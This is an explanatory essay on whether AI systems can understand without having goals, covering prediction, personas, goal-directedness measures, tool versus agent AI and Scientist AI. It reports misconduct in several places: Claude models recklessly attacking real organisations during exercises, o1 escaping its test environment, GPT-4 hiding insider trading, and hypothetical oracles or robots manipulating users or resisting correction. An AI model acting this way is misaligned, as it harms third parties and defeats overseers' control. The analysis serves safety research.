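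Kaplan is right that prediction alone does not explain what current systems can do. But scores like these depend heavily on mathematics, programming and long tasks. The GPT-4 comparison suggests that a base model already has most of what it needs to understand an exam question, and that reinforcement learning makes more difference when the answer requires a long chain of steps. Pachocki's word "harnessing" therefore fits language comprehension better than it fits solving hard mathematical problems.

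### Sutton on goals and ground truth

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that learning to predict text is the wrong place to start. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model has no goal and therefore no ground truth, because nothing in its training makes one thing the right thing to say. He doesn't think a system can have knowledge without some fact to check it against. An animal tries something, sees what happens and finds out that it was wrong, whereas a language model learns to predict what a person would say next rather than what would happen. Sutton doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal, because the prediction has no effect on the world.

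One answer is that the next word is itself a ground truth. If a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.3 and the next word is "blue", the penalty is the same whatever anybody wants. Sutton could rightly reply that this is a fact about a piece of writing, but the writing often depends on other facts. A model that correctly predicts the colours recorded for solutions in many laboratory notebooks has learned something about chemistry, although it would learn only about novels from predicting colours that novelists chose.

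Sutton's objection applies much less to a network trained on video. If someone knocks a glass off a table, the next frames show what happened to the glass rather than what somebody said about it. By Sutton's distinction, V-JEPA 2 learned about what happens next, and it did so without a goal.

In 1988 Sutton introduced temporal-difference learning, now a standard method in reinforcement learning, with the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The method uses Tuesday's forecast to improve Monday's, and so on through the week, then uses Saturday's actual weather to improve Friday's. The forecasts can be right or wrong even though the forecaster can't affect the rain and needn't care about it.

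He also objects that language models don't learn from what happens to them after training. Most of them do have this limitation, but it is a limit on when they learn and doesn't show that learning requires a goal. A network could keep learning from a live camera without ever moving it.

Sutton has a stronger case on questions about what to do. A base model's training favours whatever people were likely to write, so the model will tend to repeat a popular mistake even if it could have worked out the truth from other parts of the text. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* adds that systems trained on records of what people did can talk fluently about a plan but judge poorly whether it is feasible with the equipment they have. Feedback from acting would help them judge feasibility. The describer never has to carry out a plan, and the photograph shows whether its answer about the mug and the laptop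 is true.

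## Whether training to predict produces goals

A network that had no goals while learning to predict might still have them after training. To continue a story about a burglar, for example, a language model has to work out what the burglar would do next to get into the house. A model that can do this can also write a workable plan for a burglary, and it is not obvious whether it has a goal or only predicts what burglars do.

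### Whose goal is it?

Suppose a user asks the describer to reply as a pirate who is desperate for rum. It answers that the mug is behind the laptop and complains that the mug holds only coffee. The desire for rum belongs to the character, as ambition belongs to Macbeth rather than to the actor playing him, so the describer can express it without anything in the describer working towards getting rum.

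Suppose the user connects the describer to a shop's website and tells it to sell as many mugs as possible. If it compares possible replies and picks the one most likely to lead to a sale, it is choosing its words for their effect. It has a goal in the sense used here, but that goal comes from the prompt and disappears when the user deletes the instruction. If selling mugs were the describer's own goal, it would keep steering conversations towards mugs whichever character it was playing, and even when users asked it to stop.

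A character's goal can also have real effects. A model portraying a blackmailer, for example, can send real threats if its output goes straight to an email program. In such systems, the goal may be stored entirely outside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", a program that writes the model's prompts, calls other software and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. The harness can give the model the same instruction at every step, so the combination may pursue a goal that the model alone does not have.

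### Simulators and characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) credits the distinction between a model and its characters to earlier writers, including the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) and Shanahan and colleagues (2023), who described chatbots as playing roles. On this view, a base model is a simulator. The laws of physics govern both a mouse looking for cheese and a falling rock, but the laws don't share the mouse's goal. Similarly, a base model can continue a story about two generals at war without preferring either side, and it will have a clever villain make a fatal mistake if such stories usually end that way.

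A model whose single goal was to predict text well would have reason to make its input easier to predict, or to stop people from switching it off. Pre-training gives a base model no incentive to do either, because its output never affects the text it has to predict next. This is a reason to doubt that base models have such a goal. The idea is still partly right, because a model that works out a good plan for the fictional burglar is really planning.

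Marks and colleagues at Anthropic extend this idea to chatbots. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The user then mainly talks to that character.

Some of their evidence comes from odd effects of training. A model trained to write insecure code may also start expressing a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. This doesn't happen if the training examples include a request for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but somebody who adds security flaws unasked is probably malicious, while somebody who adds them on request is only being helpful. The training seems to have changed what sort of character the model portrays.

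Other evidence comes from patterns of activity inside the networks. In 2025 Anthropic described "persona vectors", which are patterns that control a network's character traits. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues that found a pattern reflecting how closely a model's current character resembles the Assistant. The same pattern exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Post-training therefore appears to have started from a type of character that the base model already represented.

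A model's statements about its goals are weak evidence that it has them. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including a remark about keeping its secret goal hidden, and the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI taking over the world. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal, and suggest that the model just generated a plausible secret for a fictional AI.

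### When a prediction changes its own outcome

A predictor could acquire a goal if its training rewarded it for influencing the world. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and customers take the announcement seriously. Announcing 50% makes a run 50% likely, and announcing 95% makes it 95% likely. The forecaster's penalty is the one from pre-training, −ln *p* for an outcome it gave probability *p*. On average, the penalties are:

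announcing 50%: 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.69

announcing 95%: 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.20

Both announcements are accurate, because a run then happens as often as the forecaster said it would. But if developers reward the forecaster for low penalties on live forecasts, it will do better by announcing 95% and causing the run. If announcing 5% makes a run only 5% likely, the penalty is also 0.20. This training would favour making the bank predictable, whether or not a run is the likely outcome.

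Training on past records does not push a forecaster towards predictions that make themselves come true. If half of the similar banks in the records had runs, the average penalty (log loss) is 0.69 for a forecast of 50% and 1.52 for a forecast of 95%. The forecast can't change what happened to those banks, so training moves it towards 50%.

Abram Demski and Stuart Armstrong have both discussed this problem in oracles, which are AI systems built only to answer questions. Armstrong suggests scoring an oracle only when nobody can read its answer, so that the answer's influence can't improve its score.

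Developers could also bring the push back by accident. Suppose a company trains ten forecasters on the archive, publishes each one's forecasts about a different bank, and keeps the forecaster with the best live record. It will tend to keep one whose announcements make banks predictable, although no forecaster learned to do this. This resembles Kulveit's example of the formula, in which a good explanation spreads until later models learn from it. After many rounds of selection, a forecaster's bold announcements might have the function, in Millikan's sense, of making banks predictable. The forecaster would have this as a goal only if it compared possible announcements by their expected effects.

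### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's view of belief and desire into a number. They count a system as goal-directed to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming that it is pursuing some goal. In words, their formula is:

goal-directedness = average log probability that the best goal-based model gives to the system's choices − average log probability of those choices under random guessing

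The goal-based model is chosen from a set of candidate behaviours, one for each level of success the system could have. Each candidate is the most random behaviour that achieves its level, so that the model includes no assumptions beyond the system's goal and competence. The candidate that best predicts the system is used as the model.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour just as well.

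Goal-directedness scores are lower when the goal is easy to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, a perfect player's score for that target fell. A player can easily reach a large target without aiming for it, so reaching it is little evidence of aiming.

On this measure, a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Sutton's weather forecaster therefore scores zero for any goal about whether it rains on Saturday, and a base model in training scores zero for any goal about the next word of its text. The bank forecaster could score above zero for the goal of causing bank runs. All three could score well for the goal of being accurate, because a system's predictions affect its own accuracy, so a high score for that goal doesn't distinguish a system that is trying to predict well from one that simply does.

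Researchers also learn little about a language model if they apply MacDermott and colleagues' measure only to the text the model writes, because anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. They would need to examine the text's effects and know which ones to look for. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence of goal-directedness, but do not treat a low score as proof of its absence.

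Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that someone gives it. They define this as:

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance if it fully used its abilities − random performance)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, with a typical error of about a tenth of the block's height. With four blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres and a tower of the two tallest averages 17. If a model could measure well enough to find the tallest pair every time, but its towers averaged 16.5 centimetres, it would score 0.75, because it gained only 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over choosing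 at random. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models and found that most did not fully use their abilities. The models took a fair number of measurements when their only task was to find a block's height, but every model took fewer when measuring was the first step of building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

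Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others and to be more persistent in rebuilding a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the tests measured a fairly stable property of each model. When prompted to "really go for it", Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers, but they still fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

A low score could mean that the model had other goals. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model might have given up some accuracy to be brief. A low score could also mean that the model had no goal and was writing what usually comes next in accounts of such tasks, where people seldom measure the same block ten times. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. All eight models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models do.

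### Stated motivation

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining computer code and low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion. When they rated the same tasks again, their ratings were similar (average correlation of 0.88).

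The ratings matched the models' choices fairly well. In separate sessions, the researchers offered a model two tasks and told it to choose one and do it. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. When it switched between the two, the ratings did not differ significantly.

The link with performance and effort was weaker. Another language model graded the answers. Its grades for overall performance correlated with the ratings at 0.33 to 0.41, depending on how and when the researchers asked about motivation, and its grades for effort at 0.31 to 0.44. A correlation of 0.4 means that one measure accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other. Part of this link may come from the tasks themselves. The type of task explained 68% of the variation in ratings, and a model that can't count to a billion may both rate that task low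 and do it badly.

Adding the same sentence to every task avoids that problem. When the prompt described the work as pointless or hopeless, every model put in less effort and performed worse. Offers of money, encouragement and threats all raised the ratings but had mixed effects on the work. The effect of the discouraging sentences is hard to interpret, however, because one of them said there was no point in trying hard, and a model that follows instructions might take this as permission to do less.

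Nahum and colleagues conclude that language models behave as if they have motivation, but don't claim that it exists as an inner state. Their comparison with people offers a clue about where the pattern comes from. They asked 162 people how motivated a typical person, or a typical AI, would be to do various tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of a person and 0.39 with what they expected of an AI. For example, the models rated their motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter as high, as a person might, although people expected an AI to have little interest in it.

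We would expect that if the models were portraying a character based largely on human writing. But the character's preferences also predicted which task the model would pick, so they extended beyond what the model said. All five models had gone through post-training, and Nahum and colleagues leave open which stage of training produced the pattern.

### The case against attributing agency to the model

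In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that researchers read too much into behaviour of this kind. He imagines a program that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it writes "I will trade on insider information" or "I will not", and the second determines whether it adds that it will admit this or conceal it. A quarter of the time, the program outputs a plan to trade illegally and cover it up, although it did not select the cover-up for its effect on anyone.

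In another of his examples, a user tells a language model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. If there is no randomness before that last answer, the model is in the same state in every run when the user asks, yet it may answer 7 in one run and 4 in another. The different answers therefore can't come from different choices made before the user asked. Similarly, when asked how motivated it was during a task, a model might produce an answer on the spot rather than report an earlier state. Nahum's results on choice are less open to this objection, because the ratings predicted what the models did in other sessions.

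Shkolnikov also discusses an experiment in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an illegal tip and hid this from its boss. The experimenters supplied the role and the pressure to make money. He argues that an objective is not the model's own just because it belongs to a role in the prompt, and that even evidence of a deceptive mechanism "does not establish model agency".

His own tests on two families of models had mixed results. Some behaviour that looked deceptive did not involve the proposed mechanism. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model favoured deceiving them.

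The second result suggests that something like the expected effect on the recipient influenced what the model favoured, which is close to goal-directed agency as defined here. Shkolnikov's standard is stricter, because he also requires the objective to have originated in the model rather than in its prompt or training. Few human goals would pass that test either, since people get their hunger from evolution and many of their ambitions from their parents. A system can pursue a goal it got from elsewhere, although knowing the goal's origin helps to predict when it will appear and to decide who is responsible for it.

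### What post-training changes

Marks and colleagues report the best direct comparison of a base model with its finished version. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose a task. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just as the coin landed. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, Claude systematically favoured the outcome that led to a task the Assistant prefers, while the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

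Post-training had affected more than the Assistant's own lines, because the model was completing the user's words. But a preference that distorts a prediction isn't yet a goal. The model's answer could not affect how any coin landed, and the result resembles the experiment in which volunteers who hoped to see a face were more likely to report one.

Marks and colleagues describe several explanations for such results. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model itself has goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral engine that runs characters, and the Assistant's traits have spread to everything else the model writes. They think the evidence so far does not settle which view is right.

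They also describe an intermediate view, in which post-training gives the model a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train it to say it knows nothing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, but the system as a whole conceals information it has. A similar mechanism could pursue a goal that none of the characters has, such as keeping users talking.

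Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour in a network that has no characters to draw on. For example, a network that starts with random weights can learn to play superhuman chess. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more reinforcement learning would create more opportunities for goals outside the Assistant. However, post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they had not noticed their account becoming a worse guide to behaviour.

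In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a fictional target and an environment without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, meaning that they kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm. They also tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

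The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public repository, kept stating that its surroundings were simulated despite clear signs that they were real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. An internal research model stopped after realising that the systems were real, but it continued in most replays.

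Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and found no attempts to hide what they had done. These incidents show how far a model can go in pursuing a goal given in a prompt. Like the patients who act only when prompted, the models did nothing until someone gave them a task, but they then worked on it for between 10 and 34 hours. They chose each step for its expected contribution to the task, which is goal-directed agency on the definition used here, regardless of who supplied the goal.

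It is less clear which part of training made them so reckless. Anthropic looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no definitive answer. Such reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as that training went on, and adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Changes in training may therefore have made the newer models less reckless in pursuing a task without making them any less dependent on someone else to set it.

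## Tool AI and agent AI

The Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems could do so because software carried out the commands they wrote. A developer could avoid that risk by building a tool AI, which only gives people information, instead of an agent AI, which acts. The tool would have to understand enough to be useful without having goals, and to be safe it must not acquire them in some other way.

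### A map program that drives nowhere

The best-known case for tool AI is in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, which was trying to work out how to give a very powerful AI safe goals. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would have goals.

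Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into following its advice. Karnofsky pointed out that a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action scores highest on some measure, given the available data. The tool then explains the result to its user, while the agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so they could always choose to have the software explain the result instead of acting on it.

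Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle, which AI safety researchers tended to imagine as an agent locked in a box and allowed only to answer questions. Unlike an oracle, which might want to get out, a tool would have no wants. If it needed more data, it could report this and let people decide whether to collect them. Karnofsky accepted that someone racing for power might build an agent anyway. But he thought such a person would also ignore any theory of safe goals, so the remedy would be security measures.

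The map program is closer to being an agent than the describer because it compares actions by their expected effect on the driver's arrival time. The describer only reports where the mug is. The map program still lacks goal-directed agency, because it doesn't choose its output for its effect on anyone. But connecting it to a self-driving car would create an agent. Karnofsky's proposal therefore depends on separating planning from acting, which goes beyond separating perception or language from goals.

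### What a good planner has to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that planning well already involves much of what makes an agent dangerous. A planner for hard problems can't check every possible plan, so the plan it finds depends on how it searches as well as how it scores plans. Researchers needed about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 moves or fewer. They did this by studying the problem and inventing new methods. To outdo them, a machine would also have to do original research and write its own code, which would make it much harder to predict than one that ranks roads.

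Explaining the plan is difficult too. A chess program's reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions, and nobody can tell by reading a DNA sequence that it will produce a protein that cures cancer. Programmers might make the system favour plans that people can understand, but it might then choose what to tell people based on how it will affect them. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain, and the patient despairs and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The answer is accurate in the same way as the forecast that causes the bank run it predicts.

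Yudkowsky also denied that most software gives advice. A car's stability control applies the brakes itself, and trading programs place orders within microseconds without human approval. He argued that making Karnofsky's planner safe would take much the same expertise as making a safe agent, but he did not claim that the planner was impossible, or even that it was the wrong thing to build.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that when an AI plans the best use of its owner's resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The owner could still refuse, but would first have to notice what the plan involved.

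These arguments are all about systems that search for plans. The describer can say where the mug is without comparing courses of action, so the arguments give no reason to think that seeing the mug or understanding the question requires a goal. In practice, though, people with a very capable describer would soon ask it what to do.

### Oracles and limited services

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, summarises Nick Bostrom's main points about oracles and tools in *Superintelligence* (2014). People can confine an oracle fairly easily, and some answers, such as a completed sudoku, are much easier to check than to find. But an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or make the world simpler so that its predictions came true more often. Its understanding of what counts as staying confined might also change as it learned. Even a perfectly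 safe oracle could answer a malicious user's questions.

The first two problems arise only if the oracle has a goal, such as keeping a good record of correct answers. Karnofsky's tool would not have one, but Bostrom thought that a tool would find dangerous plans once its search became powerful enough. He also suggested that an agent might sometimes be safer than a tool, because if something unforeseen happened, an agent with safe goals would probably behave better than a system with no goals, whose behaviour nobody could predict.

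Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed getting general ability from many AI services that each do a limited job. For example, one service might design bridges, another estimate their cost and a third look for faults, while engineers decide what to build. The proposal requires that no single system pursue broad goals over a long period, but a service could still plan or learn from rewards within its job. Drexler's proposal therefore doesn't require understanding without goals.

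### The map in the neocortex

The brain researcher Jeff Hawkins argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that intelligence and motivation are already separate in the human brain. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns a model of the world. Its circuits look much the same in the areas for vision, touch and language, which suggests to him that they all learn by the same method. Older parts of the brain supply hunger and fear. If a hungry person could reach food by crossing a field where tigers live, the neocortex would, on his account, represent the tigers as neutrally as the food, and the fear would come from the older parts. He compares the neocortex to a map, which can show the way to a place without any desire to go there. On this view, a machine built like the neocortex would have goals only if its designers added them.

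Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that learning and motivation depend largely on different parts of the brain. He calls these the learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and hippocampus, and the steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. But he doubts that the learning subsystem would learn much on its own. According to Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, the steering subsystem is mostly built in and determines what the learning subsystem is trained to learn.

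Byrnes once had high hopes for a tool AI that learned only by prediction. He lost enthusiasm partly because prediction alone gives a learner no basis for choosing between self-fulfilling ideas. If a person's brain predicts "I will raise my arm" and this raises the arm, the prediction was correct, but "I will keep my arm still" would have been correct too. The same is true of "when I get stuck, I will break the problem into parts". The learner needs another signal, such as a reward, to learn which habits of thought are worth having. Byrnes thinks a system without rewards could give answers that come to it at once, as GPT-3 did. He doubts that it could learn to work through a hard problem, which involves brainstorming and giving up on dead ends, but he doesn't rule it out.

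Some evidence from patients fits Byrnes's view. The professor who lost his drive could answer questions but did badly on the card-sorting test, which requires guessing. However, LD's trouble with planning mostly remained after much of his drive had returned, so damage to planning circuits may be the better explanation. DeepSeek's results fit Byrnes's view more clearly, because rewards greatly improved its model's mathematics. But those rewards were for correct answers, so a learner may need something to steer its thinking without needing any preference about the world outside the problem.

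Hawkins relies on constitutive separability because he claims that a model of the world can exist without goals. His machine would also have to learn that model without drives, so he needs developmental separability too. Byrnes doesn't dispute the constitutive claim. He doubts developmental separability for difficult thinking, and he also doubts operational separability, because a brain without rewards would have no good way to select its next thought. He has much less doubt about grammar and word meaning, which he accepts GPT-3 learned by prediction.

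Hawkins does want machines to have some motivation, remarking that nobody would want to send robots to build a base on Mars and find them lying around in the sun. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to write a steering system that produces exactly the intended motivation. He uses Stuart Russell's example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It might switch off its microphone so that nobody could tell it to fetch tea instead. Even if Hawkins is right about the neocortex, his reassurance doesn't apply to a machine once somebody gives it a goal.

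### Why agents may outperform tools

Gwern accepts that tool AIs can exist, such as image classifiers, but argues that agents will displace them. Part of the argument is economic, since human checking limits how fast a tool can be used. If checking takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. People can also become the weak point, as happened in chess played by teams of humans and computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders, but by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Agents also suit users better, since most people who ask for directions would rather be taken to their destination.

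Gwern's other argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system can get better results if it chooses which parts of its input to work on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run. Suppose a trial compares two drugs in 100 patients, and the results have a standard deviation of 1 with drug A and 3 with drug B. The variance of the estimated difference between the drugs is:

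50 patients on each: 1/50 + 9/50 = 0.20

25 on A and 75 on B: 1/25 + 9/75 = 0.16

An even split would need 125 patients to do as well. A system could move towards the better split if it used the early results to assign later patients, but not if it received only the records of a finished trial.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it works as a tool, so having the option to act can't make it worse. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

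This argument is about which systems will win, and it doesn't show that tools are impossible. The proof also doesn't establish how large the agent's advantage is, or that an agent able to refrain from a harmful action would do so. Gwern uses "agent" very broadly, and even counts a transformer's attention mechanism, which is only arithmetic, as making choices. A system that chooses what to read does have a goal, as defined here, if it compares the options by how much it expects to learn. But that goal is much narrower than making money or winning a war, and a developer could allow it without allowing those.

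Developers may also be able to combine tools and agents. A large model trained on fixed data could do most of the intellectual work for a much simpler agent that decides when to use it. That arrangement would preserve the economic advantage Gwern attributes to agents while leaving most of the understanding in a part without goals.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The claim is plausible for systems rewarded for completing tasks, but much less plausible for V-JEPA, which became better at predicting video without any task to complete.

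### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a detailed design for Scientist AI, a powerful AI without goals. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness. They aim to make the system as intelligent as possible while eliminating goal-directedness and minimizing its effects on the world. They define a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. By this definition, a classifier trained with the standard penalty, −log *p*, is not goal-directed, but it would be if its programmers gave one category twice the weight of another. This standard for having no goals is demanding, because any perceiver with limited capacity needs someone to decide which errors matter.

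The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The weight of each theory is proportional to:

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data according to the theory

Suppose theory A is 3 bits shorter than theory B, which makes it 8 times as probable before any data is considered. If B gives the observed data 4 times the probability that A does, A ends up twice as probable as B. If A then gives a 1% chance that a new chemical is harmful and B gives 40%, the combined estimate is (2/3 × 1%) + (1/3 × 40%) = 14%. A system that kept only the more probable theory would have answered 1%.

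The system also has to distinguish what is true from what people write. If an author claims in an article that a drug works, the system treats the existence of the claim as the observation. The author might have made the claim because the drug works or because they were selling it. This partly answers Sutton's complaint that models trained on text learn only what people would say.

Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to keep goals out of an AI system. Training adjusts the system to fit a fixed set of data, so it gets no reward for changing anything in the world. The system answers each question with no memory of earlier ones. Users can ask how likely an event would be if nobody saw the answer, which guards against self-fulfilling predictions. Each consistent question has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose between equally good answers based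 on their effects.

One proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit. Another proposed use is research. If hospital records fit two theories about a treatment, the system should give weight to both and suggest an experiment to tell them apart, which people would carry out.

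In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build the system. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that it had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing core components at scale. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers but no finished Scientist AI. One paper gives an updated overview of the design. Another reports that existing language models of modest size can detect when researchers have disturbed their internal activity and can identify the sentence where it happened. That work may be useful for safety, but it doesn't test whether a goal-free scientist would work.

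The main doubt is whether anyone can build such a system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried the proposed methods only on short theories in narrow fields. Perfect training would also lead to a single correct answer, but real training is always approximate. They argue that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer and so less probable, with ten extra bits making it 1,024 times less probable. But that penalty applies to the theories, and the neural network that approximates the answers is not a short theory. They reply that scheming would make the predictions of a network with limited computing power less accurate, though they agree that this needs more research.

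Users could also turn the system into an agent just by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer and reporting the results. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of Scientist AI could refuse dangerous requests, but they think laws and treaties are also needed. They accept that asking for plans could bring back some of the risks of agents even without a reward, which is close to what Yudkowsky told Karnofsky.

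Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If Gwern is right that agents learn better because they choose their own data and experiments, a guardrail trained on fixed data may fall behind. People could narrow the gap by giving it the results of experiments that agents have run. The guardrail would also have an easier job when judging a plan takes less ability than inventing one.

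### Where the control is

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* sorts AI designs by where they place the parts that set goals, grant permissions, store memories and decide when to stop. The "cut" is the boundary between a trained model and the harness around it, named by analogy with Descartes's division between mind and body. The paper classes Drexler's services and Scientist AI as "bounded services", and most current agents as "Cartesian agents", in which a model and a harness share control.

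| Design | What controls action | Main gain | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | People and institutions | Planning, checking and advice without a system that acts on its own | Persuasive or badly calibrated advice can steer people, who may stop checking it |
| Cartesian agents | A trained model and a harness that engineers write | Quick to build, and engineers can record and restrict each action | Small changes in the format of prompts can change behaviour, and errors build up over long tasks |
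| Integrated agents | Mostly the trained system itself | Better at adapting and recovering when surroundings change | Harder to build, inspect and restrain |

Errors can build up quickly. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time. Developers train such an agent on the results of its own actions partly because this can teach it to notice mistakes and recover.

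The essay predicts that control will move from the harness into the model unless someone deliberately resists this. For example, a harness might contain a rule that the agent must stop after three failed attempts. Any engineer can read and change that rule. If developers instead reward the model for completing long tasks, it may learn when to give up, and that habit will be somewhere in its weights. The harness may remain, but it will determine less of what the agent does. Developers can still restrict which tools the model uses, but they will depend more on how the model has learned to interpret those restrictions.

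The AI products sold in 2026 partly fit this prediction. That year, AI companies launched personal agents that do jobs such as sending email and shopping for their users. These launches don't reveal how much of the control is in the models and how much in the harnesses. They support Gwern's economic argument, but they are weak evidence that agents are more intelligent, because someone who wants the shopping done will choose an agent over an adviser even if the adviser is cleverer.
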